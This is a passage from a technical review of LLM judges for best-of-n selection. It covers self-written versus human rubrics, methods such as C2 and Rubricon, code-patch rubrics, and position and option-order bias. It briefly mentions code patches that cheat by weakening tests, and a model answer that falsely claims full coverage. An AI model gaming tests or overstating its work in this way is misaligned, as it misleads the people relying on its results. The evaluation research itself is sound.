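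Rubrics written by the same model can lead to opposite verdicts on the same pair. To prepare training data, Kawabata and Sugawara drew 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 other pairs and had the untrained model judge with each one. At least one rubric led to the right verdict and at least one to the wrong verdict for 93% of the pairs with Qwen3-8B and 98% with Tulu3. A pair counts even if only one of its 16 rubrics leads to a different verdict from the rest, so these figures don't contradict the small typical effect. But best-of-n with a single self-written rubric draws that rubric once and applies it to every candidate.

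### Pairs chosen to mislead the judge

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that had no rubric, one they wrote themselves, or one written by human experts. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. The researchers looked for complicated requests, for faulty reasoning behind plausible conclusions, and for pairs whose worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted, or more confident in tone. The experts wrote their rubrics from the request alone, and most of the rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria.

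| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 is right 38.8% of the time, which is worse than chance and, with this many pairs, much too low to be a chance result. The selection of pairs helps explain this. A judge with a slight bias toward long answers may do well on ordinary requests, where the longer answer is often better, but the same bias makes it repeatedly wrong on pairs chosen because the longer answer is worse. We therefore can't conclude that DeepSeek would do worse than a random draw on ordinary candidates.

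DeepSeek's own rubric added 19 points, by far the largest gain any judge got from its own rubric. Most of that gain only brought the judge up to chance, and it ended less than 8 points above chance. The four judges below it in the table gained only 1.6 to 3.1 points from their own rubrics.

Even these gains may come from the extra reasoning a judge does when it writes a rubric, rather than from the criteria, because the judges without a rubric had to give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Sun and colleagues ran newer judges on the same pairs, and GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. A self-written rubric can also make a judge less accurate. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on JudgeBench, another set of difficult pairs, in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

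Human-written rubrics, by contrast, improved on the judge's own by 22 to 28 points for every model in the table, so the judges could evidently use good criteria when given them.

### Choosing criteria and applying them

To separate the two failures, Zhang and colleagues had both Gemini and people judge 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric.

| Who judged | With a human rubric | With Gemini's rubric |
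|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the human rubric with Gemini's lowered the people's score by 31 points and Gemini's by 29. Having Gemini apply the rubric instead of people lowered the score by only 9 points with the human rubric and 7 with Gemini's. With 100 pairs, the smaller differences could be partly noise, but the larger ones couldn't. On these pairs, choosing the wrong criteria lowered scores about four times as much as applying them badly. The ratio is probably smaller on everyday requests, because the benchmark favours requests with unstated requirements, for which rubrics are hard to write.

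Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar pattern in their software experiment. They kept the candidate patches and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics fixed and changed the model that graded the patches. The selected patch worked 52.6% of the time with GPT-5-mini as the grader and 55.0% with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, a difference close to the margin of error. When they instead changed the model that wrote the rubrics from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Qwen3-32B, the figure fell from about 54% to about 43%.

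Models are still far from perfect at applying criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared model verdicts with those of experts who had marked the same answers on the same criteria. On a subset of 367 verdicts in finance, consulting and physics, GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts 72.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for people without the expertise. GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict across repeated runs on 97.2% of criteria, so having it mark an answer several times would remove few of its errors. But some of the errors probably cancel when a rubric adds up many verdicts, whereas a missing criterion affects every candidate that should have lost points for it.

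Zhang and colleagues also looked at the mistakes judges make with a correct human rubric. In one case, the rubric required a complete, usable piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. A program that adds up the marks wouldn't make this mistake, because the judge can't overrule the total. In another case, both answers failed the most important requirement, and the judge picked the one that met four of the five items. The program would pick the same answer, because it is designed to go by the total. In a third case, both answers met every requirement, and the judge made up an extra criterion to separate them. The program would have scored them as a tie.

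The wording of a criterion may also matter, as may the order of the criteria and the score options. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the rubric's text alone, without the answer, predicts a judge's verdicts better than chance. Some of this predictability could be legitimate, since some criteria are easier to meet than others, and the study doesn't establish a cause. A criterion that nearly every answer passes neither helps nor harms selection, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's total.

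### What the models leave out

Zhang and colleagues compared criteria from five rubric-writing methods with human criteria. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. CheckEval, which recovered the most, starts from general criteria that people wrote. Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric.

That second range is less bad than it sounds. One method writes 15 criteria per request, while the experts typically wrote about five, so even if the model found all five, two-thirds of its criteria would count as unmatched. An unmatched criterion can also be sensible. The share of human criteria that the models missed is better evidence, although another model did the matching and agreed with a human matcher only 79% of the time.

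More computation didn't improve accuracy. Sampling 32 rubrics instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics changed accuracy by one percentage point or less. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with eight.

This is compatible with the *C2* data, where 16 draws nearly always included a helpful rubric, because Kawabata and Sugawara could identify the helpful one only by knowing which answer was better. Without that information, a model may well have produced a good rubric but can't identify it, and the same is true of its answers.

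One of the benchmark's requests illustrates a pattern in the omissions. A user asks for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, "to handle all the cases". No single piece of code can reasonably do this, so the human rubric requires the answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The model's rubric instead requires the code to handle "all the cases", and to use particular software libraries and design patterns that the user never mentioned.

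One of the two answers is a partial converter that claims to handle everything. The other explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers a limited version. People preferred the second, but the model's rubric rejects it as incomplete and accepts the first, which is dishonest. If a generator produced three answers of the first kind and one of the second, a random draw would pick the honest one a quarter of the time, while selection with this rubric would never pick it.

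Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes a 3% rate scores higher.

Requests that a model should refuse are the extreme case. If the rubric turns each demand in the request into a criterion, a refusal fails all of them. On the benchmark's safety pairs, Gemini-3-Flash picked the preferred answer 25.3% of the time with its own rubric and 91.3% with the human one, although there are only about 80 such pairs. In all these cases the right criterion depends on noticing a problem with the request, and a generator that missed the problem while answering is unlikely to notice it while writing the rubric.

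Models can also make a good rubric worse. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) graded answers with three versions of rubrics that experts had written or used: the original, a more detailed version rewritten by a model, and a version that a model had split into weighted sub-criteria. They measured error as the average distance from the human scores, as a percentage of the scale. On responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the original rubric, 23.5% with the split one and 43.6% with the rewritten one. On school essays, all three versions had an error of 13% to 14%.

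The study used older models and measured grading error, not the ranking of answers that selection depends on. Still, in most of the combinations it tested, the extra detail from a model didn't bring the grades closer to the experts'.

The study also found that, on biology questions with a list of required points, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one point per call instead of the whole list. GPT-4.1's error was 12.0% with the whole list and 14.4% with separate calls, a difference within the margin of error. Checking points separately may therefore be worth the extra calls mainly for weaker judges.

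### Learning from preferences

The methods that improve clearly on a plain self-written rubric all bring in something the model didn't have when it read the request.

In *C2* it is a set of 5,000 pairs with a known preferred answer. For each pair, Kawabata and Sugawara compute the model's margin for the preferred answer:

$$m = \ln P(\text{preferred}) - \ln P(\text{other})$$

The margin is m₀ without a rubric and m(r) with rubric r. A rubric is helpful if m(r) is greater than both 0 and m₀, and misleading if m(r) is less than both. For example, if the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 60% without a rubric, m₀ = 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 80% (m = 1.39) is then helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% (m = −0.85) is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% (m = 0.20) is neither, because the verdict is still right.

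The program keeps the most helpful and the most misleading of the 16 rubrics for each pair. One copy of the model learns to write rubrics more like the helpful ones than the misleading ones. Another copy, the verifier, receives a rubric of either kind, and training rewards it for correctly labeling the rubric helpful or misleading and for picking the preferred answer. When the trained verifier labels a rubric misleading, the program discards the rubric and has the verifier judge without one.

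| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| The same with a self-written rubric | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

*C2* uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the verifier without a rubric. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave that verifier extra votes to match *C2*'s token use, *C2* still scored about two points higher on the benchmark they used for this test.

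The ability to reject rubrics matters most when many of them are bad. On the 300 pairs from the earlier experiment, the ordinary Qwen verifier fell from 73% to 52% as the share of poor rubrics rose from a tenth to nine-tenths, while *C2* fell from 76% to 70%. With mostly good rubrics, though, the Tulu3 version of *C2* did slightly worse than the ordinary verifier, probably because it rejected some rubrics that would have helped.

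Sun and colleagues use preferences to build a permanent stock of criteria. For each pair in a dataset of about 36,600, they ask a model what would tell the two answers apart, instead of what makes a good answer. They keep the criteria that help with the pairs their system still gets wrong or only just gets right. For a new request, a small trained selector picks six criteria from the stock without seeing the answers. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench with these criteria, 59.0% with its own rubrics, and 83.1% with the human rubrics.

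This is the best evidence that the gap comes from information rather than judging ability, since the same model judges in all three cases. The result may be somewhat inflated, because RubricBench took some of its pairs from the dataset that supplied the training pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the benchmark, but the requests and the annotators' tastes may still be similar. On safety, the learned criteria still scored well below the human ones, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

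### Testing a draft on sample answers

*Rubricon* needs no preferences between individual answers. It assumes only that one model is usually better than another. Tkachenko and colleagues collected five answers per request from GPT-5.1 and three from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. For each criterion c they computed what they call the strong–weak edge:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the strong model} - \text{pass rate of the weak model}$$

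If every answer passes a criterion, the criterion's edge is zero and it can't distinguish between those answers. If the weak model passes more often than the strong one, the criterion probably rewards the wrong thing.

GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics, and the program keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria from the other drafts and new criteria for any stated requirement that the rubric doesn't yet cover. To find loopholes, a model writes two answers, one deliberately bad and one that tries to satisfy the whole rubric. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists what is wrong or missing, and another call turns the new complaints into criteria. Finally, the program deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. The published results come from two rounds of adding and deleting.

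The deletions can matter as much as the additions. In one example, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and can't breathe properly. The first draft's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from a physician's rubric. The correlation fell to 0.42 after the additions, then rose to 0.93 after the deletions. One deleted criterion required that the answer not tell the user the problem is safe to manage at home, which even a useless answer would satisfy. This is one case with eight answers to rank, but the average over four benchmarks also rises, from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.428 for the final rubric. The best competing method reached 0.393.

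A correlation of 0.43 with expert rubrics is still modest, and the method's accuracy on RubricBench was only 59.8%. That figure leaves out pairs whose scores differed by 0.10 or less, almost half of the total. If the rubric did no better than chance on those pairs, its overall accuracy would be about 55%.

These results also may not carry over to best-of-n. The edge shows which criteria separate GPT-5.1 from a far weaker model, and the final test ranked answers from eight different models. Four candidates from a single generator are likely to be much more alike, so a criterion that detects the typical faults of Llama-3.1-8B may give all four the same mark.

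Borrowing rubrics from similar requests brings in outside knowledge with fewer resources. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves such rubrics and shows them to the model as examples. The examples reduced both missing and irrelevant criteria and helped judges prefer the better answers, but the new rubrics were more repetitive. Tkachenko and colleagues also showed the model expert rubrics for other tasks in the same dataset, and saw no improvement. Their instructions for writing criteria were already detailed, so the examples may have added little.

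### Reading the code first

To write the agentic rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues, a model first explores the software project for up to 30 steps, searching it, opening files and running commands. It can't see the hidden tests that decide whether a fix works. It then writes 13 to 26 weighted criteria on whether the fix changes the right parts of the code, addresses the bug as described, avoids cheating such as weakening the tests, and would run properly.

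This experiment measures selection directly. With Qwen3-32B as the generator and 16 candidates per bug, the results were as follows.

| How the program chooses | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 22.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% |
| Running tests that a model wrote after exploring the code | 33.6% |
| Similarity to a patch that a model wrote after exploring the code | 35.0% |
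| Direct judgment of each patch, without exploring the code | 37.1% |
| Rubric written after exploring the code | 40.6% |
| Oracle | 51.4% |

The rubric recovers 63% of the gap between the random draw and the oracle. Direct judgment, the best method that doesn't explore the code, recovers 50%. The rubric's lead of 3.5 points is not large for a test on 500 bugs, but it had a similar lead with a second generator, Qwen3-Coder.

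Exploring the code accounts for much of that lead. When the same model wrote its rubric from the bug description alone, the result with Qwen3-32B fell by 4.0 points, to slightly below direct judgment. The result with Qwen3-Coder fell by 1.4 points but stayed above direct judgment. One criterion written without access to the code was that the patch "modifies the kbd role implementation file", so a judge has to guess which file that is. After exploring the code, the model named the class and the file in its criteria.

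Criteria can also be too specific. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric's objections as real concerns, such as an unhandled special case. It classified the other 46% as being of little use, often because the rubric required one particular way of fixing the bug. A correct patch that fixes the bug another way then loses points.

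These rubrics came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another comparison was closer to a model judging itself: Qwen3-Coder explored the code and then wrote rubrics for its own candidate patches, and GPT-5 graded the patches against them. The selected patch worked about 45% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a random draw, but this improvement was only about a fifth of the available gain. Picking the patch most similar to the others, which needs no rubric, reached 47.6%.

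## Tests that change only the order

A judge's verdict should depend on the content of the answers, not their order. In a *permutation test*, the researcher changes only the order, asks the judge again, and counts how many verdicts change. The test needs no answer key, so it works as well on a wedding speech as on a maths problem.

A model may give different verdicts on the same prompt, so a changed verdict after reordering doesn't prove that order mattered. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, objects that published measurements rely on single reshuffles, which mix position bias with this noise. The paper offers a tool that runs every possible order. This is practical only for short lists, since four items have 24 orders and eight have 40,320. A control that needs fewer runs is to repeat some prompts unchanged and measure how often the verdict changes.

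A judging prompt can list candidates, score options (such as descriptions of what earns a 1, a 2 and so on) and criteria, each in an arbitrary order. Only the order of the candidates can directly favour one candidate over another. Score options and criteria usually come in the same order for every candidate, so any shift in scores that this order causes may cancel out when the program compares totals.

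### What position bias does to best-of-n

A judge that always picks the first candidate is exactly as accurate as a random draw if the candidates are independent samples listed in the order of generation. The same is true of a judge that always picks the last.

Now suppose the judge follows position on a share b of mixed pairs and picks the right answer with probability s on the rest. The right answer is equally likely to be in either place, so

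$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}b + (1-b)s$$

With b = 0.5 and s = 0.7, the judge is right in 60% of mixed pairs. If the generator is right 60% of the time, selection gains 4.8 points over a random draw, compared with 9.6 points without the bias. With more candidates, the bias also reduces the gain by the fraction b. The gain is negative only if the judge does worse than chance when it goes by content.

The result changes when order is linked to quality. Let h be the share of mixed pairs in which the right answer is in the judge's favoured position. Then q = bh + (1 − b)s, and the same judge performs as follows.

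| Right answer in the favoured place | Accuracy on mixed pairs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% |

In the first row, the judge does worse than a random draw. In the last row, it looks better than it is, since it is right only 70% of the time when it judges by content. A program could create such a link between position and correctness by sorting the candidates before passing them to the judge. On the Countdown number puzzles, for example, the shortest attempt was right much more often than a random one, so a list sorted from longest to shortest would probably start with a poor answer. Shuffling the candidates first removes the link and needs no extra calls.

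Multiple-choice questions cause another problem, because the options are in letter order and several candidates can share a letter. Suppose seven of eight candidates answer C, which is correct, and one answers A. A random draw is right 87.5% of the time, but a judge that falls back on the earliest letter wrongly picks A. Over many questions, such a judge can do worse than a random draw even if each letter is right equally often, because it ignores how many candidates gave each answer.

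### Swapping the candidates

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations, showing them every pair in both orders. On the chat prompts of MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with answers from one older model, Vicuna-13B, and had to choose one of the two. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark, the judges compared models' work with human work and could declare a tie.

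The study uses three measures. *Repetition stability* is the share of verdicts that match the most common one when the judge gets the same prompt three times. Coin tosses would average 0.75, because three tosses all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same answer after the order is swapped. Coin tosses would average 0.5, and a judge that always picks the first answer would score 0.

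*Preference fairness* measures the direction of the bias, from −1 (always the earlier answer) to +1 (always the later one). The published formula multiplies counts by proportions, but it simplifies to the share of pairs in which the two verdicts conflict and favour the later position, minus the share in which they conflict and favour the earlier one.

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
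|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.22 | 0.69 | +0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when the same prompt was repeated, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, so random variation can't explain these changes. Claude 3 Haiku is the extreme case. Its DevBench figures imply that its verdicts conflicted between the two orders and leaned towards the later answer in 76% of pairs, and the earlier one in only 1%.

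The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no overall preference for either position on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the later answer on DevBench. A correction tuned on one kind of request may therefore fail on another.

Four of the judges also picked the best of three answers. They saw each list in three orders, so that every answer appeared once in each position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner in all three orders for 68% and 67% of the lists, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 55% and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 34%. Random picks would agree 11% of the time. Even for the two most consistent judges, the winner of a single listwise call depended on the order for about a third of the lists.

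### Close candidates and newer judges

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality, while the length of the answers had little effect. Some of the link with quality is built into the measure. They estimate the quality gap from the judge's own verdicts, as the distance between a model's win rate and one half, and count a conflicting pair as half a win. The gap therefore can't exceed half the consistency, so a large gap guarantees high consistency. A real link is still plausible, since a small preference for one position matters most when the judge has little reason to prefer either answer's content.

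That is a problem for best-of-n, because its candidates all come from one generator. Most of Shi's pairs compared an answer from another model with one from Vicuna-13B, so the two answers probably differed more than four samples from the same model would.

The benchmark that LechMazur (2026) announced on X in April is closer to that case, and it includes newer judges. Each judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compares them again in the opposite order. In the first release, the median judge changed its pick in 45% of the pairs where it gave a decisive verdict both times, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66%.

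A judge that tossed a coin each time would change its pick in 50% of pairs, so the median model was only slightly more consistent than that. GPT-5.4's rate is too high for coin tossing. If a judge has no preference between the stories and picks one of the two places with probability a, it changes its pick with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

This equals 66% when a is about 0.78. GPT-5.4's verdicts on these pairs therefore look like those of a judge that ignores the content and picks the same position about 78% of the time.

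These figures overstate the harm the bias does, because choosing the worse of two nearly identical stories matters little. The choice can matter more when two candidates have nearly the same wording but differ in one number that makes one of them wrong.

### A preference that depended on the reply format

Researchers with an answer key can look for position bias without changing the order of the options, by comparing how often a judge picks each option with how often that option is right. *Selecting or Solving?* does this for its video verifiers. The clearest test is EgoSchema, which has 500 five-option questions. A is the right answer to 20.2% of them and E to 23.4%.

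Phi-3.5-Vision, the weak verifier that selected less accurately than a random draw on Video-Holmes, picked A too often, by 4.4 percentage points with 16 frames of each video and by 8.0 points with 48. It picked E only 13.4% of the time. Every stronger verifier's share of A picks was within 1.4 points of the correct share.

The prompt specified the reply format "Answer: X", but Phi often returned only the letter. Its excess of A picks came from those replies.

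| Benchmark and frames | Replies with a bare letter | Excess of A picks among them |
|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema, 16 | 315 of 500 | 6.7 points |
| EgoSchema, 48 | 268 of 500 | 13.8 points |
| Video-Holmes, 24 | 596 of 1,837 | 13.4 points |
| MLVU-Test, 24 | 197 of 502 | 27.9 points |

Among replies in the requested form, no test found a significant excess of A, although one had p = 0.0501. The questions don't explain the difference. InternVL3-38B, a stronger verifier, showed no excess on the MLVU-Test questions that Phi answered with a bare letter. When Phi's reply format for a question changed with the number of frames, its bare-letter replies favoured A more than its full ones.

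A researcher who counted only correctly formatted replies would have discarded 22% to 63% of Phi's picks and concluded that it had no position bias. But a program that returns Phi's choice has to use the incorrectly formatted picks too.

The bias explains only part of Phi's poor selection. On Video-Holmes with 24 frames, its replies in the requested form were right 53.8% of the time, still below the 55.6% of a random draw over all the questions. Those replies cover only some of the questions, so the comparison is rough. The test also doesn't distinguish a preference for the first place from a preference for the letter A, because the first option was always labelled A. To separate the two, the researcher would have to change the labels independently of the order.

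### The order of the score options

Scoring candidates in separate calls removes their order from the prompt. But the judge still chooses a score from a list, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this makes rubric scoring a kind of multiple-choice question.

The test covers six open-weight judges on four datasets. The standard prompt describes the scores in ascending order, from 1 to 5. The test uses ten orders: five rotations (12345, 23451 and so on) and the same five reversed. Across these orders, each score appears twice in each position, so a judge that ignored order would pick the score in each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserved.

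| Judge | Picks the first place | Picks the last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, even though all the judges received the same prompts. When the options are listed in the usual ascending order, Gemma's bias should raise scores and GPT-OSS-20B's should lower them.

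Option order can also bias judges on rubrics with yes/no answers. With two options, Gemma-3-27B's average bias was equivalent to picking one position about 59% of the time. For most of the judges, the bias was smallest with three or five options and larger with two or nine.

Adding the same amount to every candidate's score wouldn't change which one wins, so Xu and colleagues checked the rankings directly, on prompts with four candidate answers each. They compared the average score over the ten orders with the average of ten runs in the standard order. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. GPT-OSS-20B had both the lowest rate, on MT-Bench, and the highest, on SummEval.

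These changes probably aren't all due to bias, because averaging over orders also breaks ties. At temperature zero, ten runs in one order almost always give a candidate the same whole-number score, so four candidates might score 4, 4, 3 and 4. Over ten different orders, they might average 4.1, 3.8, 3.0 and 4.3, which replaces the three-way tie with a single winner. This may be why GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts.

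A different winner isn't necessarily better. Averaging over orders brought scores significantly closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never made them significantly worse. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083. That correlation is calculated across all the texts in a dataset, so it doesn't show how much the judge improved at ranking answers to the same request.

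### The order of the criteria

A judge that scores several criteria in one call also gives different scores depending on their order. Xu and colleagues tested this with the six criteria of HANNA (a set of short stories) and the four of SummEval. They listed the criteria in different orders and asked judges to score each from 1 to 5, without an explanation. A criterion's position had a significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 tests. On average, moving a criterion from its worst position to its best raised its score by 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest effect was 0.8 points.

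Qwen3.5-9B scored a story's "engagement" 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. If all candidates face the same order, much of this shift should cancel. But if a developer shuffles the criteria separately for each candidate, hoping to be fair, two equally engaging stories could differ by 0.77 points on that criterion alone. Using the same order, or the same few orders, for every candidate is safer.

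Judging one criterion per call avoids the problem, at the price of more calls.

### What swapping can recover

The usual remedy for position bias between two candidates is to judge each pair in both orders and toss a coin if the verdicts conflict. Suppose the judge follows position on half of mixed pairs and is right on 70% of the others. On the first half, its verdicts conflict and the coin is right 50% of the time. On the other half, its verdicts agree and are right 70% of the time. Accuracy is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 60%, the same as before, but this takes twice as many calls.

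This holds for any judge. The procedure returns the right answer every time if both verdicts are right, half the time if only one is, and never if neither is. Its expected accuracy is therefore the average over the two orders, the same as for a single call in a random order. Swapping does protect against an order linked to quality. In the case where the right answer was in the favoured place only 20% of the time, swapping would restore accuracy from 45% to 60%, but shuffling would do the same with one call.

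Swapping the order also identifies the pairs on which the judge is unreliable. The program could pass those pairs to a better judge or a person and keep the judge's other verdicts, which are right 70% of the time.

Averaging can do better if the judge gives a graded preference instead of a bare verdict. Let d be how strongly the content favours the right answer, and suppose that standing first adds a constant c. The judge's preference for the right answer is d + c when that answer comes first and d − c when it comes second. The average is

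$$\frac{(d+c)+(d-c)}{2} = d$$

With d = 0.4 and c = 1, the two preferences are 1.4 and −0.6. The verdicts conflict, so a coin toss would decide, but averaging the preferences gives 0.4, which favours the right answer.

How much averaging helps the judge in the worked example depends on the pairs where position decided the verdict. If the judge's hidden preference on those pairs is also correct 70% of the time, averaging raises overall accuracy from 60% to 70%. If it is correct 58% of the time, perhaps because those pairs are harder, accuracy rises to 64%. If there is no hidden preference, accuracy stays at 60%.

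*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares a graded method, which uses the probabilities a judge assigns to the possible verdicts, with a method that uses only the most likely verdict. The comparison used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders and wrote a short explanation before choosing.

| Judge | Most likely verdict | Graded preference |
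|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 88.6% |

The small judges gained 5 to 10 points and GPT-4o almost nothing. This is consistent with position bias hiding a real preference in the small judges, but it doesn't prove it, because graded preferences also break ties that have nothing to do with position. Position also probably doesn't add exactly the same amount to every pair, in which case the average still contains some bias.

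### Averaging over a few rubric orders

In tests by Xu and colleagues, using ten different orders of the score options improved agreement with human ratings, and most of the improvement came from the first few orders. Three orders gave 70% of it, and five gave 87%. Ten runs in the standard order gave only 8%, so the improvement came mainly from varying the order, not from repetition.

Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones, and the same was true for the order of criteria. With four candidates and one call per candidate, three orders take 12 calls instead of 4. The extra calls may be worthwhile for a strongly biased judge such as Gemma-3-27B, but the gain for a nearly neutral one is small.

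Scoring candidates separately removes their order but not the order of the score options. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the three small judges scored 1 to 4 points higher with separate scoring than with their best pairwise method, while the large judge, GPT-4o, scored 2.5 points higher with pairwise comparison.

### Instructions and reasoning

Telling the judge to ignore the order does not reliably reduce position bias. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* found that an instruction to avoid position bias made judges over 5 percentage points more likely to pick the second option when the options were labelled (A) and (B). The same instruction had different effects with other labels. Xu and colleagues found that such an instruction hardly changed the bias. Asking the judge to check the score options step by step reduced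 it by 8%, while writing the options as continuous prose increased it by 21%. Two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%, the largest reduction from any prompt they tried.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1 were still susceptible to position bias. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium greatly reduced its bias on HANNA, but raising the effort to high increased the bias somewhat.

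In one test, reasoning made the bias much worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates a position term for four small models, where zero means no preference for either position. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the term rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the preference changed direction. The models were making economic choices, not judging answers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to judging. Reasoning may increase the bias because the model starts by arguing for one option and then sticks to it.

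### Changing how the model reads the list

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace the bias to two parts of the model. *Attention* determines how much each word draws on the others. In most models it is *causal*, meaning each word can draw only on earlier ones. When a prompt contains two answers, the first can therefore affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The model also encodes how far apart words are, and the most common method favours nearby text.

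Their method, PINE, changes both parts without retraining. It lets the words in each answer draw on all the other answers, while keeping the normal reading order within an answer. It also replaces the answers' positions with a ranking. For each answer being processed, PINE measures that answer's attention to each of the others, ignoring position, and treats the one that gets the most attention as the nearest and the one that gets the least as the farthest. It ranks the answers again in the same way for the words that come after them, including the verdict.

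None of these calculations uses the original order of the answers. The first layer starts from word representations that don't depend on that order, and each layer passes on results that don't depend on it either, so the verdict must be the same for every order. PINE needs only one call, though that call takes some extra computation, whereas averaging over all orders of four candidates would take 24 calls.

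On the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, PINE consistently raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct with PINE did better than two versions of GPT-4. This gain in accuracy is stronger evidence than a drop in changed verdicts alone would be. It suggests that on those pairs the models had a useful preference that the order of the answers had been obscuring. But PINE requires access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used with models available only through an API.

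A verdict that never changes with order can still be wrong. In pilot experiments, Wang and colleagues added up the attention paid to all the words in an answer instead of averaging it. The model no longer preferred answers for their position, but it began to prefer them for their length.

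## Audits of judges on open-ended requests

A judge can give the same verdict whatever order the answers appear in and still prefer the worse one. An answer key would reveal this on a maths problem, but for a request such as "help me word this complaint", an auditor has to compare the judge's scores with a *reference*, a second set of scores from people or a stronger model. Auditors usually summarise the match as a single correlation over all the answers in the test. In an audit published in March 2026, Landesberg found that a judge can look acceptable on that measure and still produce little gain when used for best-of-n selection.

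### A correlation that mostly reflects the prompts

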